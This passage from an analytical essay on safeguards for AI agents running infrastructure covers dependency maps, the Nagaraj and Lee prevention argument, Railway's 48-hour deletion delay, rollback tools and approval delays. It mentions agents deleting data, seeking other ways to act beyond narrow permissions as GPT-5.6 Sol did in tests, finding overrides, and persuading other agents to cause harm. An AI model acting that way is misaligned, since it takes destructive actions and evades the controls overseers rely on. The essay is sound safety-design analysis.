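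Treating related trials as independent can also overstate the sample size. GuardedAct's 500 trials consisted of five faults repeated 100 times each. They provide good evidence about those five faults, but for a new kind of fault the sample size is closer to five. Even a perfect record on all five would leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate, and that assumes the five were chosen at random. Shang and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating uncertainty from the 152 original records behind their 1,249 scenarios.

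### When agents change the system between trials

If engineers plan one outage a quarter, a new dependency goes undetected for an average of a month and a half. If developers add two unwise dependencies a month, about three are undetected at any time. If agents make changes ten times as fast and are no more careful, that rises to about thirty. To get back to three, engineers would need an outage every nine days, or about 40 a year. An availability target of 99.99% would then limit each outage to about 80 seconds, which is too short to reveal a dependency that a cache hides for ten minutes.

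Agents might also undermine the test while trying to help. An agent told to keep a service running could respond to a planned Chubby outage by copying the data the service needs to another system. The next outage would cause no trouble, but the service would depend on a system that nobody had tested.

Engineers could instead run a test after each change that might matter, but they would need an up-to-date map to identify those changes. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* suggests regenerating the map automatically whenever the code changes. Agents could add dependencies that traces leave out. An agent with access to Railway's bills and account settings could have listed everything that would stop if Google suspended the account. It could also read procedures and ask staff which repairs need someone's approval.

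An agent that maintains a dependency map may record its own misunderstandings. If it believes that a volume serves only a test system, it will probably write that on the map. An independent record of network connections provides a partial check. Any connection in that record that is missing from the map is probably an undeclared dependency. If a mapped link shows no traffic, it may be obsolete or just rarely used. An agent that deleted every link it had not seen used for a month would therefore also remove the rarely used ones, which are the hardest to find again.

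Comparing two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many links are missing from both. Suppose 80 links are declared, 60 appear in traces, and 48 appear in both. The traces contain 48 of the 80 declared links, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the links that exist, there are 100 links. The two lists together contain 92, so eight are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. The method assumes that each list misses links independently of the other, but developers may well forget the same rarely used paths that traces miss, so the true number of missing links is probably higher than eight.

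## Limits on actions that do not rely on a complete map

Some safeguards still work when the dependency map is wrong. If a hosting company keeps every deleted volume for 48 hours, a customer can recover the data within that time even if nobody knew what depended on it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that only prevention, not detecting and reversing mistakes, can protect against the worst harm. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but speak only for themselves. Their monograph is preliminary, and its numbers are all illustrative and do not describe a real deployment.

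### How the monograph measures harm

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share it would lose and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR.

If each step has a probability h of being harmful and the agent takes T steps before anyone checks, the probability of at least one harmful action (PHA) is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. When h is 0.1%, PHA is about 1% for 10 steps and 39% for 500.

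SGH, the severity given harm, is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. The monograph measures BR, the blast radius, by how many records, accounts or dollars the action can reach.

Multiplying the three averages underestimates the average loss if the factors rise together. In the monograph's simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, detection harder and the blast radius larger. The true average loss was $1,775 per session, while multiplying the averages gave $838. An undeclared dependency can have a similar effect without an attacker. If a database's backups are lost with it, the blast radius is larger and the chance of repair is smaller.

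### Whether only prevention works

The first main result concerns a single agent. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least θ and happens with probability p. Without prevention, the average loss in the worst share 1 − τ of sessions is at least

θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}.

In the monograph's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and the worst share is 1%, so the minimum is nearly $30,000. Many of the simulated actions cost more than θ, which raises the figure to about $148,000. The firm is willing to accept $2,500, and according to the theorem, no amount of review or reversal can close this gap.

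The theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of such actions, the minimum falls to 1 − q of its former value. On their figures, review would have to block 98.3% of them to reduce the minimum from $148,000 to $2,500, and prevention would have to remove the same share. Prevention therefore comes out ahead only because the theorem assumes that review blocks none of these actions.

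An earlier simulation in the same chapter does let reviewers stop irreversible actions, and they block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Review alone still leaves about 660 irreversible events per million sessions, so a check that usually works may not be enough for a company whose agents run millions of sessions. This is a better argument for prevention, although a permission system with mistakes has the same weakness.

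A later chapter makes a similar claim about monitoring a running agent. If irreversible actions occur at random at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT).

At a rate of one action per 1,000 days, the probability of at least one in a year is 31%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no monitoring can change this probability. They assume that the action takes no time and that nothing the operator does while the agent is running affects the rate. A monitor that stopped half of the actions before they took effect would reduce the probability to 17%. Such a monitor is plausible, since the chapter itself describes monitors that read attempted actions before a gate that may block them.

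Nagaraj and Lee also count a mandatory delay or a confirmation step as prevention, because someone has to build it in advance. This definition is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the claim, because a delay prevents nothing unless someone then detects the mistake and cancels the action. A more accurate claim is that detection and reversal fail against an irreversible action unless someone has first slowed the action enough to catch it.

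Prevention also needs a kind of map, because someone has to know which actions are irreversible before they can take them away from an agent. The monograph's model puts these actions in a separate class from the start, but in practice an undeclared dependency can make an ordinary action irreversible, such as deleting a test volume that also holds live data. A delay on every deletion covers that case, while a ban on deleting volumes marked as live does not.

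### Many agents with the same model

The argument is stronger for flaws that many agents share. Suppose each agent has its own independent losses, averaging μ, and a flaw in their common model costs every agent a further M with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst share 1 − τ of cases approaches

μ + Mp/(1 − τ),

provided that p is no larger than 1 − τ. With μ = 0.15, M = 1, p = 3% and a worst share of 5%, the result is 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. Without the shared flaw it would fall towards 0.15. Buying more copies of the same agent therefore gives no protection against a flaw in the model.

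Using different models reduces the shared part of the loss. In the monograph's example for irreversible harm, the loss in the worst 5% of cases falls from 0.304 to 0.157 if only half the agents share the flaw. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents with different models could still fail together if they deferred to each other more under stress, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents relied on their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for people.

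Trouble can also spread from one agent to another. If each agent has links to c others on average, and a link passes the trouble on with probability q, the propagation ratio is r = cq. When r is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−rS).

At r = 2 this is about 80%. Splitting the agents into 16 unconnected groups reduces it to 5%, and simulations of random networks confirmed this. But the limit holds only if the trouble starts in one group. A faulty model update starts in all 16 at once, so separating the agents is not a substitute for using different models.

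Agents that share no credentials or tools may still talk to each other, and one can persuade another to do something harmful. In one of the monograph's examples, each affected agent affects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. The total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the agents, but an engineer who checked only the technical links would have expected outbreaks to die out. The two averages add up only if a persuaded agent can spread the trouble by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the larger average, 0.8, determines the outcome, and outbreaks stay small.

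### How a delayed deletion works

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume on the company's website:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. A background program waits for a signal. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
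4. If nobody cancels within 48 hours, the program destroys the data.

For two days after a volume is deleted, the customer can restore it without help and at almost no cost, even if nobody knew beforehand what depended on it.

The delay protects the data but not necessarily the service. Abdelwahab does not say whether programs can keep using the volume during the 48 hours. If they can't, a customer who cancels after ten hours has still lost ten hours of business.

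People at least notice an immediate outage. If an agent deletes an archive that staff open once a quarter, only the email will warn them. If the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours, about 2% of mistaken deletions go unnoticed for the full 48-hour delay. With a mean of 48 hours, 37% do. A company that closes from Friday evening to Monday morning is closed for longer than the delay.

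The safeguard also had undeclared dependencies. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, Railway deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks details of the user or the change. Railway extended the delay to its API only after the PocketOS incident, and Abdelwahab reports that it then began delaying the deletion of backups too. The published code also accepts a signal to destroy the data before the delay ends, which an agent must not be able to send. Customers need a working dashboard or API to cancel a deletion, and Railway's outage in May 2026 made both unavailable for hours.

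### Reversing actions afterwards

Other tools try to reverse an agent's actions after something goes wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS saves the system's state and keeps a list of the agent's actions. A separate agent can then reverse those actions, depending on a measure of severity. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

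These methods work best inside the system the agent controls. *Parallax* (2026) warns that sent emails and requests to other companies' services may be impossible to reverse, and recommends human approval for those that are. *Always-On Agents* points out that nobody can trace and undo a decision unless the system recorded the necessary details when it acted.

A list of what the agent did doesn't include what other programs did in response through undeclared dependencies, so reversing the agent's actions could leave those other changes in place. STRATUS might not even start the reversal if its measure of severity left out the damaged service.

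### What other limits bound

Other limits restrict different things, and each has its own way of failing:

| Limit | What it bounds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | What the agent can change directly | Another credential within reach, or a cascade from a permitted change |
| Cap on the rate of change | Number of changes before someone steps in | One change that does all the damage |
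| Staged rollout | Number of components changed before a fault appears | A fault that appears late or only under full load |
| Separate accounts and backups | Permanence of data loss, reach of one account | A shared login, encryption key or supplier |
| Splitting a grid into islands | How far a blackout spreads | Too little generation inside an island |

The best measurement of the effect of narrow permissions comes from the GuardedAct trials, where limiting an AI model to five types of repair cut the damage to unaffected services by almost half. The model had no other way to act in those trials, but in ordinary work an agent may look for one, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests.

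A permission system also restricts only the actions its designers thought of. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote about it, the feature covered two ways of exposing a service to the public internet, but not deletion.

A rate cap is useful when damage accumulates. Under a cap of ten files a minute, the agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have needed 80 hours, and someone who stopped it after half an hour would have lost 300 files. But a cap on requests would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its data after a single request. In finance, a cap can apply to money instead, like the capital limit that Knight Capital failed to enforce. For stored data, the nearest equivalent would be a cap on the share of a company's data that an agent can delete in a day.

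In a staged rollout, engineers change a few machines, wait, and then change more. Nagaraj and Lee recommend this for updates to a model that many agents use, since it exposes fewer of them to a flaw at once. The wait has to be long enough for faults to appear, and the first machines have to do realistic work. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the fault could not appear until the new orders began arriving on 1 August. Staging also fails if the first machine can damage something that all the others use, such as a database.

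Railway's off-site backups saved PocketOS's data. A backup in another account is safe from an agent only if the agent can't reach that account. Restoring the backup may also require an encryption key stored in the account that the agent deleted. Engineers can test for this by restoring the data on a new machine with no access to the original account. Even a successful restore from a nightly backup can lose up to a day of work.

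A grid island is a part of a grid that balances its own supply and demand. The Texas grid is almost a permanent island, so a collapse there in 2021 would probably have left most of the country's supply intact. That separation also meant Texas could import very little power, while two neighbouring operators imported far more and made much smaller power cuts. The weather and the size of the grids differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that separation can make a shortage worse.

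### What restraint costs

The most obvious drawback of these limits is slower repair. Suppose an agent's proposed repair has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and a reviewer catches 80% of such mistakes. Review then saves $8,000 per repair on average. If the outage costs $1,000 a minute, review is worthwhile only if it takes less than eight minutes. An undeclared dependency changes both the 1% and the 80%, because the repair is more dangerous than it looks and the reviewer is less likely to see why.

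Safeguards can also move risk elsewhere. Keeping deleted data for 48 hours is a problem if someone deleted it because it contained a stolen password or a customer's private records. Frequent approval requests may teach people to approve without reading. Nagaraj and Lee expect better monitoring to push deliberate attackers toward irreversible actions, where detection comes too late.

In an emergency, a limit designed for normal operation may block the action that would help. An engineer can add an override, but an agent that finds it can bypass the limit. Requiring a person to activate the override prevents this, but delays the response until that person acts.

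### When waiting does the damage

The monograph also supplies an argument for speed. For harm that builds up gradually, Nagaraj and Lee show that an operator must detect the problem and react before the system reaches its limit:

detection time + reaction time < remaining margin / speed of change.

In one example, a trading agent's leverage is 2 units below its limit and rises by 0.1 a second, so it will reach the limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect a problem with confidence. The same test would take more than 17 minutes if the monitor checked every 30 seconds. An approval step also adds to the reaction time.

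Delay can cause irreversible harm when a power grid is failing. In Texas in February 2021, a five-minute approval step before the final power cuts could have kept the grid's frequency low for more than nine minutes, long enough for many generators to disconnect. In Spain, staff didn't have time to switch on the remaining equipment that could have lowered the voltage.

This supports automatic action, but not always by an AI agent. In France, some of the equivalent equipment connects automatically under fixed rules, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than an agent. An agent would be most useful in emergencies that no rule covers, but there is also the least evidence about how it would behave in them.

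In computing, engineers can often separate the urgent part of a repair from the irreversible part. An agent could take a faulty server out of service immediately and leave its deletion until two days later. The agent would need permission to disconnect servers quickly, but not to destroy data. The number it can disconnect should be capped, because disconnecting too many could overload the rest.

Power cuts are harder to divide this way, because the harm in Texas came from how long they lasted. Limiting how long any household could go without power would have protected people better than delaying the first cut, but the utilities had too few circuits left to stay within such a limit.
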